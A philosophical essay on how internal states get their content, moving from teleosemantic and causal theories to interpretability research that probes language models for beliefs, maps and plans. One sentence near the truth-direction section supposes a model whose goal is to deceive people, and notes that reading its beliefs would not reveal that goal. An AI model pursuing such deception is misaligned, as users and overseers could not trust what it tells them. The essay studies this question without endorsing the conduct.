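Distances between internal states are weaker evidence for conceptual role than this suggests. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that conceptual-role semantics has traditionally also required sensitivity to inference and to how concepts combine. The closeness of "and" to "or" in a model's internal states does not show which inferences either word allows. Piantadosi and Hill require something similar in their own example, where a symbol means AND only if it combines with TRUE and FALSE in the right way. They also report that models succeed at quantitative reasoning, which is better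 evidence because a model that treated "and" as "or" could hardly reason well.

Other replies concern reference. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) argues that even theories based on inference need some interaction with the world. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, describes two current positions. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière hold that relations between words are not enough for reference, and that a model's internal states must carry information about things in the world and have been selected for carrying it. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue instead that a model's words may refer because people had already used them to refer, just as we can refer to the mathematician Peano without having met him. Rhee accepts that models may inherit reference, but wants an explanation of how training turns the traces of human use into numerical relations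 that guide what a model writes.

When Piantadosi and Hill wrote, researchers were divided on the broader question of whether a text-only model could understand language. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of researchers in language processing agreed that one could, in a non-trivial sense.

Twin Earth helps to separate these claims. If engineers on each planet trained a language model in the same way on identical texts, all written before anyone had analysed the local liquid, the two models would have identical weights. If "water" refers to H₂O in one model's output and to XYZ in the other's, the difference must come from where the texts originated. Piantadosi and Hill could still be right that both models have learned much of the inner role. The colour experiments fit this division well, because a model that needs only a few examples to connect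 its colour words with colours has presumably learned most of the structure already.

### What would have to follow from G?

The original robot's state G becomes active when the green lamp is in view and drives the robot towards it. If nothing else follows from G, its conceptual role is too limited for it to mean *charger*, because G doesn't affect what the robot expects to find at the lamp and isn't affected by what happens there. It's doubtful whether G even means *lamp*, since the robot draws no conclusions that depend on the light coming from a lamp. The role supports little more than *green over there*.

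A robot could have a state with a richer role. Suppose that it has a symbol, C, which can occur both in its map and in its plans, and that it makes the following inferences:

- If C is here and the robot docks with it, the battery level will rise.
- If the robot has docked here and the level has not risen, either C is not here or C is not working.
- If C has moved, the old route no longer leads to it.
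- If someone switches off the green lamp, nothing follows about where C is.

The last two inferences distinguish C from the lamp. The one about failure distinguishes a charger from a place where the battery fills up, because a charger is still a charger after it loses power, while the battery no longer fills up at that place. To test which of these C represents, the engineers could unplug the charger and supply power through a bare metal plate elsewhere in the room. If the robot used the plate but still applied C to the unplugged device, and expected that device to work again after a repair, C would have the role of *charger*. If the robot transferred C to the plate instead, *place with power* would fit better.

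The engineers would also have to decide which inferences determine C's content. If all of them did, C's content would change whenever the robot learned that the charger had moved, and the robot could not look for the same thing before and after the move. It seems better to count only the lasting connections between C, docking and the battery, and to treat the current location as something the robot believes about the charger. The engineers can defend this choice because those connections explain how the robot behaves wherever the charger is, but the theory itself contains no rule for choosing which part of the role to count.

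The difficulty with cows and horses could return too. Suppose the robot also needs oil, which it gets from a pump, and it reasons about the pump with a symbol O exactly as it reasons about the charger with C. The two patterns of inference match, but C is connected to the battery gauge and O to the oil gauge. Short-armed roles can include this difference because they extend as far as the robot's sensors.

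They can't include anything further away. Imagine two identical robots in identical buildings, each of which uses C as a name for the one charger it has always used. If engineers swap the robots while both are switched off, each will drive to a charger it has never used once it is switched back on. Nothing inside either robot has changed, and each makes the same inferences with C as before. If C still names the old charger, that is because the robot used it in the past.

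## Internal symbols and their ties to the world

The two swapped robots make the same inferences with C, so if C names a different charger in each, the difference must come from their ties to the world. In Jerry Fodor's theory of mind, the role of an inner symbol makes a state a belief or a desire, and the symbol's connection with things outside gives the state its content.

### Symbols in boxes

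In *The Language of Thought* (1975), Fodor revived the medieval idea that people think in an inner language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* states his account of belief as a rule that holds for any proposition *p*:

*X believes that p exactly when some inner symbol S means that p and X believes\* S.*

The asterisk marks a relation that functionalists hope to define by its causal role. Philosophers often say that S is in X's "belief box", which is shorthand for that role, and desires have a separate box. Mary walks to the refrigerator because a sentence in her belief box means that there is orange juice there, and a sentence in her desire box means that she drinks some. Aydede (2000), in *On the Type/Token Relation of Mental Representations*, adds that each attitude has its own relation, so the relation that makes one symbol a belief never makes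 another a desire. G fits this scheme badly because it may be both a report and a command.

The robot that reasons with C fits better. Its belief box contains *C is under the green lamp*, and its desire box contains *the robot is docked at C*. Whatever fixes the meaning of C affects both the robot's beliefs and its goal, because C occurs in both, so an interpreter can't read C as *charger* in the belief and *lamp* in the desire just to fit the robot's movements.

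Fodor's slogan was "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation". Dennett objected with the example of a chess program that a rival programmer described as thinking "it should get its queen out early". This description helped to predict the program's moves, although no symbol in the program meant this. Fodor replied by distinguishing symbols from the rules for handling them. The program needs symbols for the positions on the board, but it can follow a rule without having a symbol for the rule. By the same reasoning, a robot whose wiring simply turns it towards green light does not have the goal of reaching a green lamp, even if it is useful to talk as if it did.

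### Why structure is not enough

Porot and Mandelbaum's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* (2025) describes the hypothesis as a thesis about the structure of mental representations. The hypothesis belongs to a family of theories on which much of thinking is formal computation. A formal computation depends on the shapes of symbols, not their meanings, much as a program can alphabetize words whatever they mean. Fodor can therefore explain how someone infers *Moby Dick is a mammal* from *whales are mammals* and *Moby Dick is a whale*, but the same steps would occur if the symbols were about something else.

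Complex symbols get their content from their parts, so the problem is where the simplest symbols get theirs. Jacob (2020) explains in *Coping with informational atomism* that Fodor would not appeal to conceptual roles, because he thought they led to holism. Fodor held that each simple symbol has its content independently of all the others. On his view, having the concept of an elm means having a brain state that depends, by a law of nature, on elms. Someone who can't tell an elm from a beech can still have the concept, since she can ask a botanist. Fodor thought the botanist contributes no more to the concept's content than a telescope contributes to the content of "star".

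On the crudest version of this idea, a symbol represents whatever causes it. If a horse seen in poor light sets off the dog symbol, then the symbol represents dogs or horses, not just dogs. This is called the disjunction problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* points out that a microelectrode could also set off someone's dog symbol, and so could the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" Even a real dog sets off the symbol only by way of a pattern on the retina, which is also a cause of the symbol.

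### A frog, a fly and a black dot

The standard test case is a frog that snaps at anything small, dark and moving. In a pond this usually feeds it, because most such things are flies, but the frog also snaps at a black pellet flicked past it. The frog has misperceived the pellet if its visual state means *fly*, but not if the state means *small, dark, moving thing*. On the crude theory the state means *fly or pellet*, so the frog can never be wrong.

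Fred Dretske replaced causation with a stricter relation, indication. A state of type R indicates C if and only if, given R and suitable background conditions, the probability of C is 1. If only visitors ring the doorbells in a neighbourhood, a ringing doorbell indicates a visitor. If people start making doorbells out of nuts, and squirrels begin to ring them, a ringing doorbell no longer indicates a visitor. In a pond with pellets, the frog's state therefore indicates at best something small, dark and moving, rather than flies.

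If a state represented whatever it indicates, it could never misrepresent, so Dretske proposed that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating. It acquires this function when evolution or learning recruits it to indicate something and cause a movement. A state can fail to perform its function, just as a broken fuel gauge can.

Dretske himself found a difficulty in certain marine bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets direct them downwards, into sediment with little oxygen, where they thrive. A bar magnet can lead them upwards to their deaths. The bacteria have then made a mistake if the function of their magnets is to indicate such sediment, but not if it is to indicate the local direction of magnetic north. Evolution favoured both kinds of indication, since the bacteria find the sediment by following the field.

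In 1986 Dretske suggested that a state has determinate content only in a creature that can keep learning new ways to detect the same thing, because then no fixed list of signs could be the state's content instead of the thing itself. Barry Loewer replied that the list is fixed after all, since learning stops at death. On Dretske's suggestion, innate perception would also lack determinate content, including the frog's if its response is innate. Dretske later gave up the requirement, except for content that explains behaviour.

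### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor tried to separate the right causes from the wrong ones without mentioning functions. On his theory, a symbol means X if it meets three conditions:

- It is a law that Xs cause the symbol.
- Anything else that causes the symbol does so only because Xs do, and not the other way round.
- This dependence holds now, and is not just a fact about how the symbol came to have its causes.

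Foxes cause the dog symbol only because people mistake them for dogs. If dogs stopped causing the symbol, foxes would stop too, but dogs would still cause it even if foxes stopped.

In the frog's case, the rule favours *small, dark, moving thing*. Flies trigger the state only because they look like that. If small, dark, moving things stopped triggering it, so would flies, but if all flies turned white, dark pellets would still trigger it. By the same reasoning, though, the content seems to be a pattern on the frog's retina. Dark specks trigger the state only by producing that pattern, which would still trigger it if specks started to look different. We recognise dogs by many sights and sounds, so no single pattern can be the content of our symbol for them. But then each pattern's effect may be independent of the others, in which case there is no law on which all the rest depend.

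Microelectrodes raise a simpler problem, since they would cause the dog symbol whether or not dogs did. The most serious doubt is about why foxes' ability to cause the symbol should depend on dogs' ability to cause it. This dependence is easy to explain if the symbol already means *dog*, but Fodor was supposed to be explaining that meaning. Jacob leaves open whether the theory begs the question in this way.

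### Functions from selection

Other philosophers think Dretske was right to appeal to functions but disagree about which ones matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that, on the usual notion, an item's function is whatever past items of its type did that led selection to favour them. Hearts both pump and thump, but only pumping helped our ancestors survive, so only pumping is the heart's function. A diseased heart that can't pump still has that function.

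Ruth Millikan starts from the "consumer", the system that uses a representation. The content is whatever had to be true for past consumers to do what led selection to favour them. In the frog, the consumer is the tongue-snapping system, which fed the frog's ancestors only when there was food where they snapped. The state that triggers snapping therefore means *frog food*, and it is mistaken when the frog snaps at a pellet. This rule doesn't require the state to be reliable. A beaver's tail splash can mean danger even if most splashes are false alarms, as long as diving for cover has saved beavers often enough.

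Karen Neander starts from the system that produces the representation. Evolution can favour a system for responding to something only if earlier systems of that kind did respond to it. The visual systems of ancestral frogs responded to small, dark, moving things but not to their nutritional value, so on her theory the frog's visual state represents something small, dark and moving. She denies that it represents the pattern on the retina, because frogs responded to the pattern as a means of responding to the object, and not the reverse. Her theory still allows for misperception, as when a frog with a damaged thalamus tries to catch an experimenter's hand or its own limbs.

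David Papineau starts with desires, and takes a desire's content to be the effect for which selection favoured it. A belief's content is then whatever must be true for acting on it to satisfy the desire. If a desire for food sends someone to the fridge, the accompanying belief is that there is food in the fridge. New desires are a problem for this account. Someone might want to dance round a magnolia tree wearing two carrots for horns, which presumably nobody has wanted before, so no past effect could give the desire its content. Papineau can answer that people build new desires from familiar concepts, but he must then explain which desires work this way. He also thinks that content is indeterminate in creatures without distinct beliefs and desires, which may include frogs and simple robots.

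Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu illustrates the difference between Millikan's and Neander's theories. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them an inner state, B, which red things cause and which they enjoy. These kimu climb a hill every morning to see the sunrise or some red flowers. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. On Millikan's theory, B means that there are fewer snorf this way, and she accepts this result. Pietroski objects that a kimu might not recognise a snorf right in front of it, and would run eagerly towards a red flag surrounded by snorf. On Neander's theory, B means *red*.

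Pietroski's flag is the same kind of test as moving the charger away from the green lamp. It is good evidence of what the kimu respond to. But the absence of snorf explains why kimu have B at all, so whether the test also shows what B is about depends on what we want content to explain.

### Can selection separate what always went together?

Fodor argued that functions are as indeterminate as the contents they are supposed to fix. If the flies in a frog's pond were the only small, dark, moving things there, snapping at flies would have been exactly as useful to the frog as snapping at small, dark, moving things. Evolution could not then have favoured a detector of flies over a detector of such things.

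The usual reply is that selection is a causal process, so it can depend on just one of two properties even if they always occur together. The heart, for example, was selected for its pumping, although it also thumps. Suppose every fly in the pond hummed at a pitch no frog could hear, and the hum affected nothing else. The humming would not help explain why frogs snap.

This reply rules out properties that played no causal role, but a fly's look and its nutritional value both played one. The look triggered the snap, and the nutrition kept the frog alive. Selection history includes both facts, so a theorist needs a further rule to determine which one fixes the content. Millikan's rule picks the nutritional benefit, while Neander's picks the look that triggers the snap. Nicholas Agar includes both, so on his view the frog represents small, dark, moving food.

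### Structure, and Newman's objection

Structural theories instead tie internal states to the world through shared structure. A road map represents a region partly because distances between its marks correspond to distances between towns, and an inner map could represent a maze in the same way. This account helps little with a single yes-or-no state like the frog's, which has too little structure.

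Even a complicated structure does not by itself settle which objects a set of symbols stands for. The mathematician Max Newman made this point in 1928 against Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the physical world. Four marks in a row can be paired with any four objects, such as a spoon, the moon, a shoe and a charger. If two objects count as "neighbours" whenever their marks are next to each other, the objects have exactly the structure of the row. This holds for all 24 possible pairings, and with ten marks and ten objects there are more than 3.6 million.

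Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick showed GPT-3 some grids of typed numbers with a few directions labelled, and the model correctly extended the labels to other directions. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* reports that it could also do this when the researchers had rotated the grids, so that the labels no longer matched ordinary usage. The relations among the model's directions fitted either assignment of labels, and the examples determined which one it used. The paper concedes that structure alone may not fix the referent.

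Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) meets Newman's objection by combining structure with information and function. Shea first identifies the outcomes that a system produces robustly, from many starting points and despite disturbances, and that natural selection, learning or the system's own survival has stabilised. Robust outcomes that the system was deliberately designed to produce also count. He then looks for the correlations or structural correspondences with the world that the system exploits to achieve those outcomes. The content of the system's internal states comes from the relation that most directly explains its success.

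In a rat's brain, for example, some cells become active in particular places, and cells for neighbouring places tend to activate one another. If the rat uses these links to plan routes to food, it arrives because the links correspond to the layout of the maze, not because they also correspond to some arbitrary relation among spoons and shoes. For the frog, Shea's rule plausibly gives *food there*, since the state's correlation with dark specks helps feed the frog only because specks are usually food.

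### What counts as selection for a trained network?

Theories that appeal to selection need not restrict it to evolution. Dretske allowed conditioning, and Papineau allowed learning. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* argues that training a neural network also counts as selection, because it keeps the weights that reduce the loss, a measure of the network's errors. Unlike random mutation, training adjusts the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. The paper considers this difference irrelevant, which seems right, since in both cases a structure exists because of what structures like it did.

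A language model's loss falls when it gives a higher probability to the word that comes next. This suggests that its states have the function of predicting text. They might still represent the world, because keeping track of physics helps the model predict a physics textbook. But where most writers repeat the same mistake, the loss also falls when the model repeats it. A state that training preserved for that reason has the function of matching what people write, whether or not what they write is true.

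For the robot, a reward replaces the loss. Selection depends on what actually produced the reward, which may not be what the engineers wanted it to measure. They might have used a meter on the battery, or found it easier to reward the robot for being close to the lamp.

Fodor explained why a general theory of content can't rely on the engineers' intentions to settle what a symbol means. Suppose a teacher trains a student to apply a symbol to dogs. Just after the last lesson, the student sees her first fox, and it sets off the symbol. A fox would have done the same during the lessons, so the training fits *dog or fox* as well as it fits *dog*. We could exclude foxes by appealing to what the teacher meant, but the teacher's intention also has content, which is what the theory was supposed to explain.

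This circularity matters less for a machine, whose makers already have minds. We can say that the robot is *for* charging itself because its makers built it for that. But an intention that never affected the reward or the training rooms does not explain why the robot has the states it has. If such an intention fixed the content anyway, engineers could give a robot the right goal just by intending it to have that goal.

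The training data correspond to the frog's pond. They determine which differences could affect the loss or the reward, though they do not select anything by themselves. If some training rooms had contained a green lamp without a charger, going to the lamp would sometimes have failed, and training could have weakened G.

A state's function can also depend on when selection occurred. A penguin's flippers no longer have the function of flight because recent selection has not maintained it, and some philosophers hold that only recent selection determines function. Developers often train a language model to predict text and then reward it for helpful answers, so on this view a state that survives both stages may have lost its original function. Theories of learned functions also face the difficulty that nobody can say exactly when a child has finished learning a word. Networks avoid this difficulty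 because their training ends when developers freeze the weights.

### Swampman

On teleological theories, content requires a history of selection, so something without such a history has no content. Davidson's Swampman, an accidental duplicate of Davidson created by lightning, would greet Davidson's friends and make remarks they found witty, but on these theories he would believe and want nothing. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* reports an informal survey of philosophers who favour naturalism, in which this implication was the main reason for not accepting such theories.

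Dretske replied by imagining another accident, in which a storm in a junkyard assembles a replica of his old car, identical except that the needle of its "fuel gauge" doesn't move with the fuel. Nothing ever gave the gauge the job of measuring fuel, so it isn't failing at that job, though it looks designed and we are tempted to call it broken. If the appearance of design misleads us about the gauge, it may also mislead us about Swampman's thoughts.

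Millikan and Neander compare their theories to the discovery that water is H₂O. Just as the liquid on Twin Earth would seem to be water without being water, Swampman's states might seem to have content without having it. On this reply, we should choose the theory that best accounts for real creatures and accept what it implies about imaginary ones.

The reply is weaker for experience. If Swampman's brain is in the same state as Davidson's when Davidson looks at a tomato, it presumably seems to Swampman that he is seeing something red, and this appears to be a state with content. Dretske was prepared to protect the theory by denying that Swampman has any experiences, but many people will find that denial harder to believe than the theory itself.

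Fodor objected more generally that science should classify things by their causal powers, which Swampman shares with Davidson. Biology does not always classify things this way. If we classified kidneys by what they can do now, we would have to exclude the failed kidneys of people on dialysis.

On the asymmetric dependence theory, by contrast, Swampman's states have content at once, because content depends only on the laws that hold now. On Shea's account, they would begin to acquire content as he learned from the results of his actions or those results kept him alive. An ordinary copy of a trained network does not raise the problem, because copying passes on weights that training selected, much as reproduction passes on genes. Swampman's counterpart would be a network whose weights came from a random number generator and happened to match those of a trained network.

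### Lamp or charger?

The table applies the theories to the original robot's state G, assuming that its reward came from a battery meter.

| Theory | What decides the matter | Content of G |
|---|---|---|
| Function of indicating (Dretske) | What G indicated during training | Undecided between green light, lamp and charger |
| Asymmetric dependence (Fodor) | Which of G's present causes the others depend on | Green light, or its pattern on the camera sensor |
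| Function of the producer (Neander) | What training favoured the visual system for responding to | Green lamp |
| Function of the consumer (Millikan) | What had to be there for past trips to earn the reward | Charger |
| Structure alone | What shares G's structure | Nothing definite |
| Combined account (Shea) | Which relation best explains how trips filled the battery | Probably charger |

When the engineers move the charger and the robot drives to the green lamp, its behaviour suggests that it wants the lamp. Millikan's theory implies that G still means *charger* and that the robot has made a mistake. No number of further trips to the lamp would change this, because they would not alter what earned the reward in training. Only further training could give G a new content. On interpretationism, by contrast, enough useless trips would eventually make the lamp the better interpretation.

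Even *charger* may be more precise than the robot's history can establish. Past trips required a working charger, a source of current and a place where the battery would fill, all in the same spot. This example supports the philosopher Frances Egan's claim, in the online discussion *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, that no existing informational or teleological theory yields content as fine-grained and determinate as we usually take mental content to be.

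Selection can nevertheless give internal states different contents in robots that are otherwise alike. Suppose that engineers train two robots from the same initial weights in identical rooms, where the charger always sits under a lamp. One robot's reward comes from a battery meter, and the other's comes from a detector that registers the lamp. The two signals can match at every step, in which case training makes the same changes to both networks. The robots then end up with the same weights and would behave identically in every room. But the charger caused the reward for one and the lamp caused it for the other, so on Millikan's theory, G means *charger* in the first robot and *lamp* in the second.

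## Reading beliefs and plans from a neural network's activations

If Millikan is right about the two robots with identical weights, engineers who examined only those weights could not discover that the robots have different goals. They might still find out whether each network tracks its target's location and plans a route there. Researchers look for such states with probes, which give evidence of what information, in Chalmers's sense, a network's internal activity carries, and with interventions, which give evidence of how the network uses that information.

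### Probes and interventions

A neural network processes its input in layers. At each layer it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, from the numbers at the layer before, and its weights determine how it combines those earlier numbers. A language model computes a separate list for each token, which is a word or part of a word, and uses the last token's list at the final layer to predict the next token. Chalmers suggests that the weights would hold lasting beliefs, like a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France, while the activations would hold the system's current judgements.

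Suppose the engineers want to know whether the robot's network represents where the charger is. They can train and test a probe in three steps:

1. They put the robot in many rooms and record the charger's position in each, along with the activations at one layer of the network.
2. They train a small classifier to predict the position from those activations alone.
3. They test the classifier in new rooms.

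If the classifier does well, the activations carry information about the charger's position. A linear probe only multiplies each activation by a fixed number and adds up the results, so its success means that the feature corresponds to a direction in the space of possible activations. A nonlinear probe can combine the activations in more complicated ways. Either kind would mislead the engineers if they used only the original training rooms, because in those rooms a probe for the charger's position would work equally well for the lamp's.

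In an intervention, researchers change some activations and check whether the output changes as their interpretation predicts. For example, given "I ate these", a language model should assign a higher probability to "apples" than to "apple". If researchers edit its activations for "these" from plural to singular, and "apple" becomes more likely, they have evidence that the model was using the feature they edited. They can also copy activations from a run on one input into a run on another, a method called patching.

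Chalmers describes an experiment in which researchers gave the language model GPT-J the words "The Eiffel Tower is in" and corrupted the activations for the tower's name, so that the model no longer answered "Paris". They then restored the original activations layer by layer and found that certain middle layers mattered most for recovering the answer. By retraining one of these layers, they could make the model place the tower in Rome and advise visitors to fly there. But when they gave the edited model "Rome has a tower called", it did not answer "the Eiffel Tower". Someone who believed that the tower was in Rome would complete both sentences accordingly, so the edit changed at most part of a belief's usual role.

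### The Othello experiments

The best-known early use of both methods involved the board game Othello. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves, without showing it the board or the rules. Using probes, they could then tell from the model's activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%.

As *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* explains, this result alone does not show that the model kept track of the board. Its activations might have recorded only the list of moves, and the probe might have learned the rules during training and used them to work out the board. Li and colleagues therefore edited the activations to encode a different board. The model's predicted moves changed to suit the new board, even when no legal game could have produced it.

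The original probes were nonlinear. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that linear probes also worked if they labelled the squares by whether the pieces on them belonged to the current player or the opponent, instead of by colour. Friedman and Duede take this as a warning that a probe can find only the concepts researchers think to look for.

### Three conditions for representation

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns these methods into a test for claims about what a model represents. She divides the model at the layer of interest. The upstream part turns an input into activations, and the downstream part turns the activations into an output. On her account, a pattern of activations represents a property of the input if it meets three conditions:

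- Information: the activations carry information about the property.
- Use: the model uses that information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: the activations could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property for some input.

In one of Harding's examples, the language model BERT judges whether sentences are grammatical, and it wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". A researcher suggests that it took "waltzes" for a verb. To test this, she could first check that a probe can read a word's part of speech from the activations. She could then remove that information and see whether the model's judgements get worse. She could also edit the activations for "waltzes" so that later layers treat the word as a noun. If the model then accepts the sentence, it probably made the mistake because it had misrepresented "waltzes" as a verb.

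Harding intends the conditions as building blocks for many theories of content, including Millikan's, Neander's and conceptual-role theories, so they do not decide between those theories. She also takes the model's task as given, defined by a set of inputs and a measure of how good each output is. *Representation in large language models* objects that a general account of representation should not depend on a task in this way. This dependence is a serious limitation for a study of goals, where the system's task is what is in dispute.

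### Four conditions for belief

A part of speech is one narrow property, whereas a believer can take almost any claim to be true or false. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask what an internal state would have to be like for a language model to use it as a mark of truth. They propose four conditions, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

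- Accuracy: on questions where the model ought to know the answer, the claims it marks as true mostly are true.
- Coherence: the marks are consistent. A claim and its negation get opposite marks, rewording a claim makes no difference, and the marks extend to combinations of claims.
- Uniformity: the same method of reading the marks works for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- Use: the model relies on the marks, in a way that suits belief, to decide what to write.

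Accuracy and use correspond to Harding's first two conditions, but coherence and uniformity are not among her conditions. Her third condition adds nothing here, because a model that can mark claims as true can also mark false claims as true.

Herrmann and Levinstein compare accuracy to the interpretationists' principle of charity. They admit that Lewis's version, under which we attribute the beliefs that would be reasonable on the subject's evidence, may be more appealing in theory. They choose truth as the standard because it is easier to check, and because true beliefs would help explain why models perform so well. They allow that reasonableness might be the better standard for a model trained on deliberately misleading text.

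The uniformity requirement is partly for our convenience. A model might keep track of truth in a different way for every subject. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that such a model would have beliefs in some sense, though no single representation of truth. Lack of uniformity is therefore weaker evidence against belief than lack of use, since it may reflect only the limits of our methods.

### Is there a direction for truth?

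In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to tell true sentences from false ones using a language model's activations, with high accuracy. But their sentences included no negations, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". When Levinstein and Herrmann negated the sentences in a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% (guessing would give about 50%). Training the probes on some other negated sentences did not solve the problem.

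Adding negations to the data is easy, but separating truth from other properties is harder. Researchers need sentences whose truth is settled, and among those, the true ones are nearly the same as the ones that are easy to verify online or that most Westerners believe. Collin Burns and colleagues tried to avoid labels by searching for coherence. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a believer should be confident that it is even only if she doubts that it is odd. Coherence doesn't isolate truth either, because what most Westerners believe is also fairly coherent.

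Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that in sufficiently large models, the activations for true and false statements separate along a line. The direction found on one set of statements often separated true from false in other sets, and editing activations along it could make a model treat a true statement as false. But the direction sometimes differed between positive and negative statements about the same cities.

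Lennart Bürger and colleagues explain this by proposing two directions. One separates true from false statements however they are phrased, while the other reverses when a statement is negated. The second direction could have caused the early probes' errors. Suppose, for example, a true affirmative sentence scores +1 on both directions and a false one scores −1 on both. A probe that adds the two scores gets +2 or −2 and classifies every affirmative sentence correctly. A true negated sentence scores +1 on the first direction and −1 on the second, and a false one scores −1 and +1. Both sums are 0, so the probe does no better than chance on negated sentences.

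Evidence now supports the claim that large models internally distinguish true from false statements, across many subjects and even when the statements are negated. There is weaker evidence that they use this distinction as people use beliefs. Marks and Tegmark changed a model's answer about whether a statement was true, but a belief should also affect other decisions. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest pushing the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity, then asking the model what to take out in the rain. If it recommended a newspaper, the state would be functioning more like a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein add that nobody yet has a comprehensive test of this kind, partly because we know little about what else guides a model's output. True beliefs would help a model whether its goal was to inform us or to deceive us, so we could not learn which goal it had by finding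 its beliefs.

### A language model in a maze

An agent's beliefs are easier to compare with its actions when its task is simple. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B as it moved through square grids to a marked goal. The grids had sides of 7, 9, 11, 13 or 15 cells and ranged from open rooms to mazes. The model saw the whole grid as text before every move and could go up, down, left or right.

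Its moves became less accurate as the grids got larger and had more walls. But it did equally well when the researchers rotated or reflected a grid, or swapped the start and the goal, so it was not relying on a particular layout.

The model was less consistent when the grid contained a key. When the key opened a door on the way to the goal, the model always collected the key and reached the goal. When there was no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games. On an interpretationist view, it might have had a weak desire for the key, or a false belief that the key would be useful.

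The researchers then trained probes to classify each grid cell as open, a wall, the agent or the goal, using the activations for the last few tokens of the prompt, just before the model began to reason. On grids of side 11, a linear probe identified 39.1% of cells correctly and a nonlinear one 75.7%. The decoded maps were blurred, with the nonlinear probe often labelling several neighbouring cells as the goal, and it was worse at finding walls. Its top predictions for the agent's and goal's positions were less than two steps off on average, even on the largest grids.

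After the model had reasoned about its move, the overall accuracy of the decoded maps fell from about 75% to 60%, but its next move became easier to decode. The researchers trained another kind of probe to predict the next ten moves all at once, so that it could not build a plausible route by working out each move from the one before. It predicted the first move correctly 41.5% of the time from activations before the reasoning and 66.5% of the time from those after it. It predicted the first five moves together more accurately from the earlier activations, but still got all five right only 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would succeed about 0.1% of the time, though a probe could beat that just by learning which routes are common. Larger probes were not consistently better, which is some evidence that the probes were not solving the maze themselves.

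### Did the model act on the decoded map?

A mistaken move might be sensible for an agent with the wrong map, like the robot that drives to the lamp because its map shows the charger there. Arghal and colleagues checked this by working out the best moves on each decoded map. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9% were optimal on the decoded map. They conclude that inaccurate representations, rather than a lack of goal-directedness, can explain a substantial share of the failures.

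This conclusion calls for caution. About 87% of the model's moves were optimal on the real grid, so the real grid predicted its behaviour better than the decoded map that supposedly showed what it believed. When a move was wrong by the decoded map, it was usually right on the real grid, in 87% of cases on the smallest grids and 61% on the largest. The model evidently had better information than the probe recovered. Some mistakes will also match a wrong map by chance, because in open space two of the four moves often bring the agent closer to its goal.

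Arghal and colleagues attribute part of the gap to choosing only the most likely position for the agent and for the goal. When they allowed several candidate positions for each, the decoded maps accounted for more of the model's moves than the real grid did. This may reflect uncertainty in the model, as they suggest. But allowing more candidates also makes any move more likely to count as optimal, so the improvement is hard to interpret without a comparison that controls for this.

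The interventions are more informative. The researchers paired small grids that differed only in the position of the agent or the goal and had no optimal first move in common. They then copied activations from a run on one grid into a run on the other. Copying a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Copying every layer at once did change it, but only when the activations copied were those of the tokens describing the grid or the token just before the answer. As a control, they also copied activations between grids that called for the same move. The move stayed the same in all 144 cases, so the procedure itself did not disrupt the model.

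The successful patches do not show that the model was using the particular map the probe had found, because they copied every layer. Replacing everything the model has computed about the words that describe a grid is nearly the same as showing it the other grid, and replacing everything at the token before the answer nearly replaces the answer. By Harding's standards, the study provides good evidence that the map carries information about the grid but little evidence that the model uses it. The information the model acts on may be spread over many layers, as Arghal and colleagues propose, in which case changing one layer leaves enough of it intact elsewhere.

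Even a successful intervention on the map would have been evidence only of a belief-like state. The probe's "goal" label refers to the cell that the prompt marked as the goal. A model told to avoid that cell would also have to track the cell's position, and a probe might read that position equally well. To look for a state that works like a desire, researchers could give the model the same grids with different instructions and see which activations change with the instructions while the map stays the same.

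### Changing a plan

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, had more success with interventions. They studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The network had learned by trial and error, with no built-in model of the game or planning procedure. The researchers first probed it for concepts that a planner would need, then traced how plans formed in its activations, and finally changed the plans to check that they affected its behaviour.

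The network's plans emerged in training at the same time as it began to benefit from extra time to compute before it moved, as we would expect of a planner. Its method resembled a search that works forwards from the current position and backwards from the end at the same time.

This is better evidence of use than the maze study provides, but researchers who find a plan may still not know the network's goal, because the plan's destination may be only a means to something else. To identify the goal, they would also have to see how the network makes a new plan when the old one fails.

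Language models also plan. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* describes research in which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku activated features for possible rhyming words before it wrote the line that would end in one of them. Such a state may not be an intention. The philosopher Williams doubts that it involves the commitment that people's intentions do, because a rhyme that the model does not use can still influence how it writes the line. Friedman and Duede reply that people often carry out one plan in a way that keeps another available. For example, a traveller who intends to catch the 5 o'clock train may still choose a route that passes the bus station.

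### When the interpreter's map does the work

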